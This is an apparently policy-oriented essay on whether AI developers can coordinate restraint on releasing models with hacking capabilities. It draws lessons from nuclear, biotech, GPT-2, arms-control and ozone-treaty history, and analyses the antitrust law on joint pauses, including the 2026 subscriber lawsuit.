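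The most valuable secret may have been the finding by Fermi and a colleague that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite suitable for a reactor. Pegram asked Fermi to keep this quiet. German physicists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, probably because their graphite was impure, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But American secrecy only partly explains Germany's mistake. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle pointed out the problem of impurities in 1941, but the army considered purer graphite too expensive.

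The silence was also a clue that secret work was under way. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and was surprised that Americans did not respond. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals in a university library and noticed that well-known fission researchers had stopped publishing. He inferred that they were secretly building a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April. Soviet spies had already reported on British plans, so the letter was only one reason the Soviet Union resumed its own work. It tested a bomb in August 1949. Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025) point out in *A Cold War Model for AI* that the American monopoly had lasted only four years.

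AI developers now announce the kind of information that Flerov had to infer from missing papers. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it told every competitor that a model could have dangerous offensive capabilities. Defenders needed the warning, but an outsider who knows that a goal is reachable will invest more confidently in reaching it.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

By early November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing nuclear weapons. Each had made its own promise, without a signed agreement, while their diplomats negotiated a treaty in Geneva. The heads of AI companies similarly made separate statements about pacing in September 2026.

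France wanted its own nuclear force and was not part of the talks. In November 1959 the United Nations General Assembly asked France not to test in the Sahara, but on 13 February 1960 France exploded a bomb of about 70 kilotons in Algeria, more than four times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. By the end of April 1961 it had exploded three more. Ghana froze French assets and Nigeria broke off diplomatic relations. The three members continued their pause despite the French tests.

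The members could continue to hold back without losing much. The American and Soviet governments learned almost nothing about making better weapons from a French explosion, and a few French bombs didn't alter the balance between two countries that had thousands. Each member's restraint was still worth nearly as much to the others as before the French test.

The Soviet Union ended the nuclear testing moratorium, announcing on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing and exploding a bomb two days later. Its statement complained that France, a member of the Western alliance that had stayed outside the moratorium, had gone on testing. France's tests were probably more of a pretext than a cause. Khrushchev had told Soviet weapons scientists of the decision in July, during a crisis over Berlin, and had overruled an objection from Andrei Sakharov, one of the country's leading bomb designers.

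The Soviet Union then exploded more than 50 bombs by the end of the year, including the largest ever tested, at about 50 megatons. It must have prepared for these tests during the pause. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. Fudenberg and Koh modelled this danger of hidden progress, which in this case came from a country that had joined the pause.

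In 1963 the same three governments signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. France and China refused to sign. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980. The treaty still greatly reduced radioactive fallout, because the countries that signed had produced most of it. Fallout follows the sum rule, so the members' restraint helped regardless of what France and China did.

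### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1980

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and put the resulting recombinant DNA into a living cell, usually a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that an altered strain might escape and spread cancer-causing virus genes or resistance to antibiotics.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert genes from animal viruses. Nobody is known to have broken the pause. Researchers had to give up little, since the pause covered only some experiments and was due for review at a conference within months. The field was also small enough for its members to know who could do the work.

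At the conference, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, about 140 people, mostly scientists, replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, turned the scheme into guidelines.

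The NIH enforced the guidelines by threatening to withdraw its grants, so it had no hold over companies without them. Genentech, later the best known of the new biotechnology companies, had been founded two months before the guidelines were released. Companies generally said they would follow the rules, but they objected to disclosing their plans and to a ten-litre limit on the volume of bacteria they could grow. Bills in Congress to bind everyone failed in 1977 and 1978, and in 1980 the NIH settled for a scheme that companies could join voluntarily. Cambridge, Massachusetts, closed the gap locally in February 1977 with an ordinance that covered anyone doing recombinant DNA work within the city limits, whoever funded it.

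Several groups were then racing to make insulin in bacteria. Genentech used a gene that chemists had assembled from scratch, which the guidelines treated more leniently than one copied from human tissue. University researchers in San Francisco, who depended on public money, inserted a rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that the NIH hadn't yet certified. They destroyed the material, and the press reported the breach later in 1977. The best-known breach therefore came from researchers bound by the guidelines and under competitive pressure. No comparable breach by a company came to light, although companies also had fewer people checking their work.

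The rules became looser from 1978 onwards because experiments suggested that the danger was much smaller than biologists had feared, so the case is a weak test of whether companies would have stayed careful. Precautions were also fairly cheap, and an accident at one company would probably have led to a law covering all of them. The companies never faced a dangerous technique that was also the most profitable one, so we don't know what they would have done in that situation.

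Hardly anyone at Asilomar knew about another outsider, Biopreparat, a secret organisation that the Soviet government was setting up at about the same time. It developed biological weapons and used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Western governments had little idea of its size until one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The claim that everyone complied with the pause covers only people whose work others could see, although the pause was aimed at accidents rather than weapons programmes.

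### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly convincing paragraphs on any subject. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a version about one-twelfth the size of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. It released larger versions in May and August and planned to watch for misuse at each stage.

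Two days after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, both recently students at Brown University, published their own copy of the full-sized model. The computing cost about $50,000. They reasoned that others could do the same, and that researchers needed a large model to learn how to detect machine-written text. OpenAI released the original on 5 November and reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

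By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would release a copy but decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others. A group in Seattle released a similar model in stages. Most of the outsiders were therefore willing to hold back, but one release was still enough to make such a model public, as the unilateralist's curse described by Bostrom and colleagues would predict.

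If OpenAI would otherwise have published in February, its restraint gained just over six months. That is close to the lag in hacking ability in 2026, although models by then cost vastly more to build. Researchers made some use of the time, and OpenAI's final release came with a detector that recognised about 95% of GPT-2's output. Critics at the time accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and the lack of visible harm seems to support them. But the outcome doesn't show whether restraint was reasonable in February, when nobody knew how people would use the model.

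### Cold War missile limits

Participants in the AI debate more often cite treaties between governments than any of these cases. In a television interview quoted by Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026), Amodei recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union "each had 10,000 nuclear missiles pointed at each other" and still agreed that this was too many. Amodei wants similar talks with China about a speed limit for AI. (The figure fits long-range warheads better than missiles.)

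The comparison supports the idea that enemies can agree to limits without trusting each other. Amodei's version also starts from a shared interest, because no government wants terrorists to have biological weapons. Governments may also share an interest in stopping criminals who attack hospitals and banks. But the missile treaties differed from an AI agreement in ways that matter for outsiders.

When the first agreement on missile launchers was signed in 1972, only the United States and the Soviet Union had large arsenals. It let the Soviet Union keep about 2,350 launchers and the United States about 1,700. Britain, France and China had so few that neither superpower needed them to sign. Soviet negotiators claimed the right to build more missile submarines if Britain and France did, but the United States rejected the claim. That kind of demand makes sense for missiles, because a government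 can offset a rival's 50 new ones with 50 of its own, but building another hacking model doesn't offset one that criminals have downloaded.

Outsiders eventually became a problem even for missile treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against missiles. New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace* traces some of the early strain on American-Russian arms control after the Cold War to the growing missile threat from other countries, North Korea above all. The United States wanted at least a limited defence against such countries. Bolton PAC's *Our enemies are proliferating, so we must adapt* recounts with approval that President Bush withdrew from the treaty in December 2001 to build one. Just Security's *The Future of Arms Control* argues that America can't accept limits with Russia alone while China remains unconstrained. The missile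 treaty could last about 30 years with countries outside it because building an arsenal is slow, whereas outsiders catch up in hacking within months.

The two sides also had roughly equal forces when they agreed, whereas Amodei's plan would preserve an American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. China's first response fits that expectation. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the Chinese commerce ministry criticized an essay that called for restraint and also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips.

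Seeking an advantage doesn't by itself rule out an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as separate aims of negotiation, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. But the other side also has to gain something, and so far China has been offered little besides safety.

Verification is harder to judge. Anthropic has conceded that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. It added that earlier inspection regimes took decades to build and that any country that carried on in secret could take the lead. However, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about a proposal by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates that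 about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another.

Inspectors could probably find AI data centres, but from outside they couldn't tell whether the chips were training a hacking model or answering customers' questions. Two Soviet treaty violations show why this matters. American satellites spotted a large radar station in Siberia that broke the missile-defence treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach. During the same years, the Soviet agency Biopreparat broke the ban on biological weapons in ordinary-looking laboratories and went largely undetected. An AI agreement that only counted data centres would leave room for hidden violations inside them.

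Sceptics also cite the Cold War as evidence against restraint. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) expects China to sign limits and then cheat, as it says the Soviet Union did, while American courts hold American companies to them. Heinrichs argues in *Relearning Escalation Dynamics* that unilateral American restraint in the 1960s and early 1970s did nothing to slow the Soviet build-up, and that a later American build-up forced the Soviet Union to negotiate. But the restraint was only partial. The United States stopped adding land-based missiles in 1967 but soon began to fit several warheads on each. The 1972 agreement allowed this because it limited launchers rather than warheads, and the number of warheads on both sides rose for years afterwards. A limit on the computing power used for training could fail in the same way if developers found methods that needed less of it, as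 Zhipu did when it improved GLM-5.3's hacking ability through post-training alone.

Negotiators could count missiles, but a lead in AI is harder to define. Bauschard (2026) notes in *The Race to What?* that one country might have the best model for mathematics while another has more robots in its factories. Fear of a rival's lead can also be mistaken. In the late 1950s, American experts firmly believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. Anyone can test open-weight models, which reduces this uncertainty, but outsiders can still only guess at the abilities of Chinese models they haven't tested.

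### How alike are these cases to AI models that can hack?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* compares AI development with successful arms control on eight dimensions and judges AI less favourable on most. The table is a rougher comparison that includes the scientific cases. Its entries are judgements, and several would have been different if made a year or two earlier or later.

| Case | Who had the capability | Would others see a breach? | Commercial stakes | How easily could others copy it? | Harm from a single breach |
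|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | Two leading groups, with others close behind | Yes, in print | Modest (hopes of nuclear power) | Easy to read, but a bomb took years and huge factories | High |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Three countries, then four | Yes, except very small tests | Almost none | Very hard | Low |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–80 | Dozens of laboratories | Rarely | Low at first, high by 1977 | Easy for trained biologists | Feared to be high, proved low |
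| GPT-2, 2019 | At least six groups within six months | Yes, if they published it | Low | About $50,000 | Low |
| Missile limits, from 1972 | Two large arsenals | Usually, by satellite | None for the governments | Very hard | Low |
| Hacking models, 2026 | Roughly ten developers | Yes for published weights, no for secret training | Very high | A free download, once published | High if attackers use it before repairs |

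These rows can't give a reliable success rate, because people remember these cases for involving the atomic bomb, the start of biotechnology or the company that later made ChatGPT. The rows leave out forgotten appeals that everyone ignored, as well as dangerous results that a scientist quietly withheld and nobody else found, which no historian would know about. The rate would also depend on the date chosen, since secrecy about fission had failed by April 1939 but was working in the summer of 1940.

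The cases are more useful for showing how restraint breaks down. Hacking models most resemble the fission results, because a breach means publishing something others can use. But a government that read the French paper still needed six years and an enormous industrial effort to build a bomb, and no criminal could do it at all. Someone who downloads a hacking model has the finished product, so in that respect an AI developer outside an agreement can do more damage than Joliot could.

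The physicists were worse off in another respect. They had no way to make a city withstand an atomic bomb, so a delay helped only if the war ended before the bomb was ready. Delaying a hacking model by six months can provide lasting protection, because software can be repaired in that time.

Members also caused several of the failures. The Soviet Union ended the test moratorium, the United States left the missile-defence treaty, and a publicly funded laboratory broke the guidelines on recombinant DNA. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google face stronger temptations to abandon restraint than any of these did, except perhaps the Soviet government, because a company that releases first can win customers as well as prestige. An outsider can make leaving easier by giving a member an excuse, as France did for the Soviet Union in 1961.

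Some of the physicists' methods would transfer quite well to AI. Breit's committee made it easier for physicists to withhold papers by protecting their claims to priority, and the biologists limited their pause to a few experiments and set a time to review it. AI companies could likewise agree to postpone one kind of release until a fixed date, which would be easier to accept than an indefinite slowdown. They also need a quick way to check rumours about one another. Joliot's group refused to withhold its results partly because of a mistaken press release, and Szilard's correction reached Paris only after the group had cabled its first answer. An AI developer could just as easily mistake a competitor's benchmark score or a leaked product name for evidence that the competitor had broken the agreement.

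## What may competing developers lawfully agree?

AI companies that jointly postponed a product might break antitrust law. That law hardly mattered when biologists agreed to postpone experiments in 1974, because they weren't competing for customers. An American company may delay its own model and warn others about dangers. It takes on much more legal risk if it agrees on a delay with its competitors or joins them in pressuring a developer that stays outside, though these steps could do the most for containment.

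### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove that two or more independent parties made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably. The agreement needn't be in writing, but companies don't break Section 1 just by watching one another and acting alike. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint should be dismissed if it alleges similar behaviour but no facts that point to an agreement.

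A unilateral delay therefore raises little concern. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay in November, it made no deal with a competitor. Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a promise in OpenAI's charter is legally riskier. OpenAI commits itself to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it. OpenAI plans to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", any of which might violate Section 1.

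Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, courts judge it in one of two ways. A few kinds, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are illegal per se, which means courts won't consider whether they had any benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, and the defendants then try to show that it also benefits competition, such as by improving a product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefits.

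Agreements to limit output usually fall into the per se group, and a joint pause looks like one. For the general rule on output limits, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Supreme Court's opinion in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football. The Court applied the rule of reason in that case because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things, but it still found the restriction illegal. AI developers can build models without agreeing on anything, so they would have more trouble than a football league in avoiding the per se rule.

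Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't party to any sale.

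Developers could also argue that a safer model is a better product. That argument would work for safeguards that stop a model from deleting its owner's files. It is less convincing for safeguards against hacking, because the victims are mostly other people and some customers want a model that can hack.

### From sharing warnings to slowing down together

No court has ruled on any of these steps for AI developers, so the table gives likely outcomes.

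| Conduct | Does each firm still decide alone when to release? | Likely treatment | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Yes | Low risk, and partly exempt by statute | Adding release dates or research plans |
| Common tests | Yes | Rule of reason | Using a test to shut out a competitor |
| Selective access | Yes | Low risk if one supplier picks its own customers | Competitors jointly choosing whom to leave out |
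| Agreed release conditions | No, if a model fails them | Uncertain | Conditions broader than the danger |
| Agreed slowdown | No | Serious risk of per se illegality | Penalties and notices that also prove the agreement |

The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of jailbreaks and threat reports belongs in the first row. Congress exempted some such sharing from antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers signs of cyberattacks and ways of defending against them. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already protects AI developers who share relevant research, but would prefer an explicit exemption. The act does not permit boycotts or exchanges about future competitive planning, which would probably include release dates. Its protection has also been unreliable, since Congress let the act lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025.

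Common tests are a little riskier. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead suggests they may have feared that including unreleased models would draw attention from regulators. If so, antitrust law hinders containment, because testing by a competitor could do the most good before a model is public.

A 1980s statute, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. Companies could probably design joint safety research to qualify. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it doesn't protect an agreement among developers to hold a model back.

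### Coordinated pausing, in four versions

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have worked out the most detailed scheme for a joint pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and find ways to make it safe.
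5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose company A's new model can break into well-defended systems, so A stops work on it. Companies B and C are training similar models, and whether they can lawfully stop too depends on why they stop.

In the voluntary version, A announces the failure, and B and C each decide what to do under public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk here, since the companies haven't agreed on anything. But B or C could ignore the announcement.

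Under a formal agreement, A, B and C promise one another that all will stop if any model fails. This promise makes the pause more dependable, but it is also an agreement among competitors to supply less, which a court might find illegal without considering the danger.

In the third version, each company signs its own contract with an auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. A and B have no contract with each other, and Felstead finds this easier to defend. But B's output still falls when A's model fails. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, and courts can find an agreement among the companies if each signed on the understanding that the others would.

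In a fourth version, a law requires the pause, which removes most of the antitrust problem because the companies are following the law rather than an agreement with one another.

| Version | What makes B stop when A's model fails | Antitrust risk | Would the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision | Low | Only while B wants it to |
| Common auditor | Its contract with the auditor | Medium | Probably, while the contracts last |
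| Formal agreement | Its promise to A and C | High | Probably, if breaches have consequences |
| Legal duty | A statute | Very low | Yes, within the law's reach |

Felstead identifies a dilemma in the first three versions. A pause works better if companies commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and punish anyone who breaks the deal. But each of those features also helps a plaintiff prove that the deal existed and what its terms were.

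There may be a partial solution. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, each firm keeps to a safe pace because it can see its rival doing the same, and it would race if the rival raced. When companies keep prices high in this way without discussing it, economists call it tacit collusion, and Section 1 generally doesn't prohibit it. Developers could therefore lawfully keep to a safe pace if each decided for itself based on public evidence.

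Competing developers would have a weaker legal case if they arranged to show each other their unreleased progress, even though in the same model this sometimes keeps pacing stable. An evaluator working inside two rival companies could reduce the legal risk by publicly reporting whether each keeps its published commitments, without telling either about the other's progress.

### Pressure on outsiders

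Suppose the members agree on a pause, but one developer stays out and plans to publish its weights. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all rent out computing power, might jointly refuse to rent any to the outsider, or members might tell their customers to stop using the outsider's models. Either would expose them to a claim of group boycott, in which competitors act together to cut another firm off from suppliers or customers.

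A good motive does little to excuse competitors who jointly refuse to deal with another company. In the 1930s, American dress designers agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1941 and held that the boycott would not have been justified even if the copying had been illegal. AI developers would be in a similar position if they jointly refused to deal with a company because it had distilled their models.

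A safety test can also support a boycott claim. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas burners had failed to get an industry association's seal of approval. It alleged that its competitors had influenced the tests and that gas companies wouldn't supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed.

Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), courts have mostly limited the per se rule to boycotts by firms that have market power or control something competitors need. The large cloud companies might well fit that description. A cloud company could still decide on its own not to serve the outsider, and the members could jointly ask Congress to regulate the outsider, because antitrust law doesn't prohibit lobbying.

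Outsiders also affect how a court would weigh the pause itself under the rule of reason. If an outsider sells a comparable model, customers can buy that instead, so the members' agreement does less harm to competition. The agreement probably also does less for safety, since criminals can buy the same model. If every developer joins, the agreement contains the capability best but leaves customers no alternative, and that is when a cartel is most harmful.

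### Does Glasswing shut rivals out?

A member may also face a claim for leaving others out of its own programme. Singh, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that Project Glasswing could violate Section 1 in two ways. First, the partners share technical information and best practices, and the US Justice Department has made clear that exchanging information can be illegal even if it doesn't lead to price-fixing. Second, the partners got Mythos Preview while their competitors did not, which a court might treat as a joint refusal to deal.

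Singh expects the second problem to give large companies a head start. Google could repair its browser while competitors waited, and CrowdStrike could use a tool that smaller security firms lacked. Once similar models became public, the excluded firms would be more exposed. Singh also objects that Anthropic never explained how it decided which companies' software was critical.

The browser example does not support the argument, because Mozilla, whose Firefox competes with Google's Chrome, also had Mythos Preview. The concern about small security firms is more serious, but the claim depends on who decided to exclude them. A supplier can generally choose its customers, and the Supreme Court held in *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998) that the per se rule against boycotts applies only to agreements between direct competitors. Google, Microsoft and Amazon do compete with Anthropic in AI, so a plaintiff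 would look for evidence that they helped choose who got access. If Anthropic chose alone, as it appears to have done, the claim is weak.

The exclusion was also short. In June, Anthropic widened access and released a public model of the same class. A longer exclusive period would be harder to defend, especially if partners used the model to improve their products as well as repair them.

Singh's fairly modest remedy is for companies to describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued several of these letters for medical suppliers working together. For Glasswing, a letter could limit how long access stays exclusive, what partners may share, and what they may use the model for.

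### The lawsuit over the September statements

On 18 September 2026, six days after four AI leaders publicly supported pacing, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

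The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and press reports, without any leaked emails or minutes. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They allege a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't claim the safety concerns are fake, and the per se rule wouldn't require them to.

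The plaintiffs also use the request for an exemption as evidence. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs cite this to show that the companies knew the legal risk. Altman had said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver, and they cite this to show intent. If courts accept this reasoning, companies will have a reason to stop asking openly whether coordination is legal.

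The public statements seem to be weak evidence of an agreement on speed, because Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to admit outside evaluators but nobody promised to slow down. The plaintiffs could make more use of a remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That work was probably lawful if the companies were designing safety tests, but it might not have been if they were discussing release dates.

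The subscribers also need to show harm. OpenAI and Google both had new flagship models on the market by October, so a jury might doubt that anyone had slowed down. The subscribers could reply that the models would have been better or released sooner without the agreement, but that is hard to prove. A threat of future harm could be enough to get a court order.

No ruling or other development has been reported since the case was filed. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to private agreements between profit-making companies. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies lobbying for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

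### Should Congress grant an exemption?

The companies have asked for different things, or at least the reports describe their requests differently. In his essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let developers discuss a common pace but might not let them agree on one.

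Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had still not enacted one when the subscribers sued in September.

Federal officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption but less definite about cooperation. In April Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" without companies breaking the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, as Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious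 of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion, and argued that the companies wanted barriers against new competitors. That same month another senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

Opposition also comes from people who want tighter control of the industry. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Critics have some historical support. In 1980, steel companies packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic pipes for electrical wiring out of its model code, and the Supreme Court later refused them antitrust immunity. Developers of closed models could similarly use a safety standard against open-weight competitors, even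 if some open-weight models are dangerous.

Others think existing law leaves enough room. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more safety work together than the debate suggests, through several routes that differ in protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports unattributed answers on this question from a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, for example through prompt business review letters. One warned that if safety could justify less competition, companies would soon offer other social goals as excuses.

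The Justice Department and the FTC could easily issue guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and began asking for views on new ones in February 2026. But guidance and review letters only indicate what federal agencies intend to do and don't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so a letter would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. A company that fears years of litigation and triple damages needs protection from Congress.

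Felstead wants that protection to be narrow. Congress could amend the joint-research statute to let companies agree to limit output if they can show that the limits are linked to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability. The process would have to be transparent, temporary and open to review. This would suit a pause on one kind of hacking model much better than it would suit a general slowdown.

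Antitrust law does not seem to have been the main obstacle to restraint in 2026. Every delay that year was a company's own decision, and the Forum's members exchanged threat information without a new exemption. Antitrust fears may have discouraged joint tests of unreleased models, and they could matter more if developers tried to agree on a pace. But a waiver would only permit members to coordinate, so Zhipu and Meta could still stay out.

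### European law

An American exemption wouldn't protect developers in Europe, where all the large ones have customers. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It allows an exception if an agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place.

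Under these rules, the European Commission has allowed one agreement about technology and punished another. In a decision published in 2000, it allowed manufacturers to agree to stop selling their least energy-efficient washing machines, counting the environmental benefit to society as well as the savings to buyers. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

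AI developers would want a pause to resemble the washing-machine agreement, in which companies withdrew a harmful product and the public shared the benefit. An agreement to slow all AI research would be more like the carmakers' deal, because it could also delay improvements in safety and defence.

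## What draws outsiders in or makes staying out costly?

Developers that jointly cut off an outsider risk a boycott claim, but a government can lawfully apply the same pressure. In the past, such pressure worked best when members controlled something that outsiders needed and could get by joining. AI developers need advanced chips, customers and permission to sell in large markets. The American government can withhold all three from an American company. It can withhold less from a Chinese company, and very little from someone who has already downloaded a model's weights.

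### The ozone treaty's trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, two dozen countries agreed to cut back on CFCs. A country that stayed out would still benefit from the healthier ozone layer, and its factories could take over the customers that members' factories had to give up.

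The treaty removed that second advantage. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members. Later, they also had to stop selling CFCs to non-members and stop buying refrigerators and air conditioners containing CFCs from them. Members could exempt a non-member that kept to the treaty's limits. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, which together used two-thirds of the world's CFCs, had ratified it, so outsiders stood to lose most of the market.

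Poorer countries objected that they had done little of the damage to the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to make their cuts, and in 1990 its members set up a fund to pay the poorer countries' extra costs. The fund began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

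Barrett found that punishing free riders usually hurts whoever does the punishing, but the import ban helped members' own manufacturers. Some of them, such as the American company DuPont, also had substitutes to sell. The penalty also has to be large enough. In the earlier example of eight firms, once four were holding back, each of the other four gained 2.5 by staying out. A penalty of 3 would bring them all in, and no firm would then gain by leaving.

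Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so the Montreal Protocol did some good even before every country joined. It also survived cheating after 2012, when factories mostly in eastern China secretly resumed making one CFC. Scientists noticed it in air samples, and emissions fell again by 2019. The spread of AI models that can hack leaves much less room for error, because a single developer can be enough to cause it.

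### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident hurt every American company with a reactor, because regulators imposed new rules on all of them and the public lost confidence in nuclear power. Later that year the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator of an American nuclear plant now belongs to it.

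INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years, including engineers from other companies, and grades the plant from 1 to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but INPO has announced them at meetings of the companies' chief executives. The operators also own a mutual insurer, which requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal rules require operators to carry more than $1 billion of property insurance, so an operator that left INPO might not be able to stay in business.

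Operators also have money at stake in each other's safety. If an accident at any American nuclear plant costs more than that plant's own liability insurance covers, every operator has to contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors.

Peer pressure alone wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO then wrote a blunt letter to the company's directors, and the company's chairman and president had left by early 1988.

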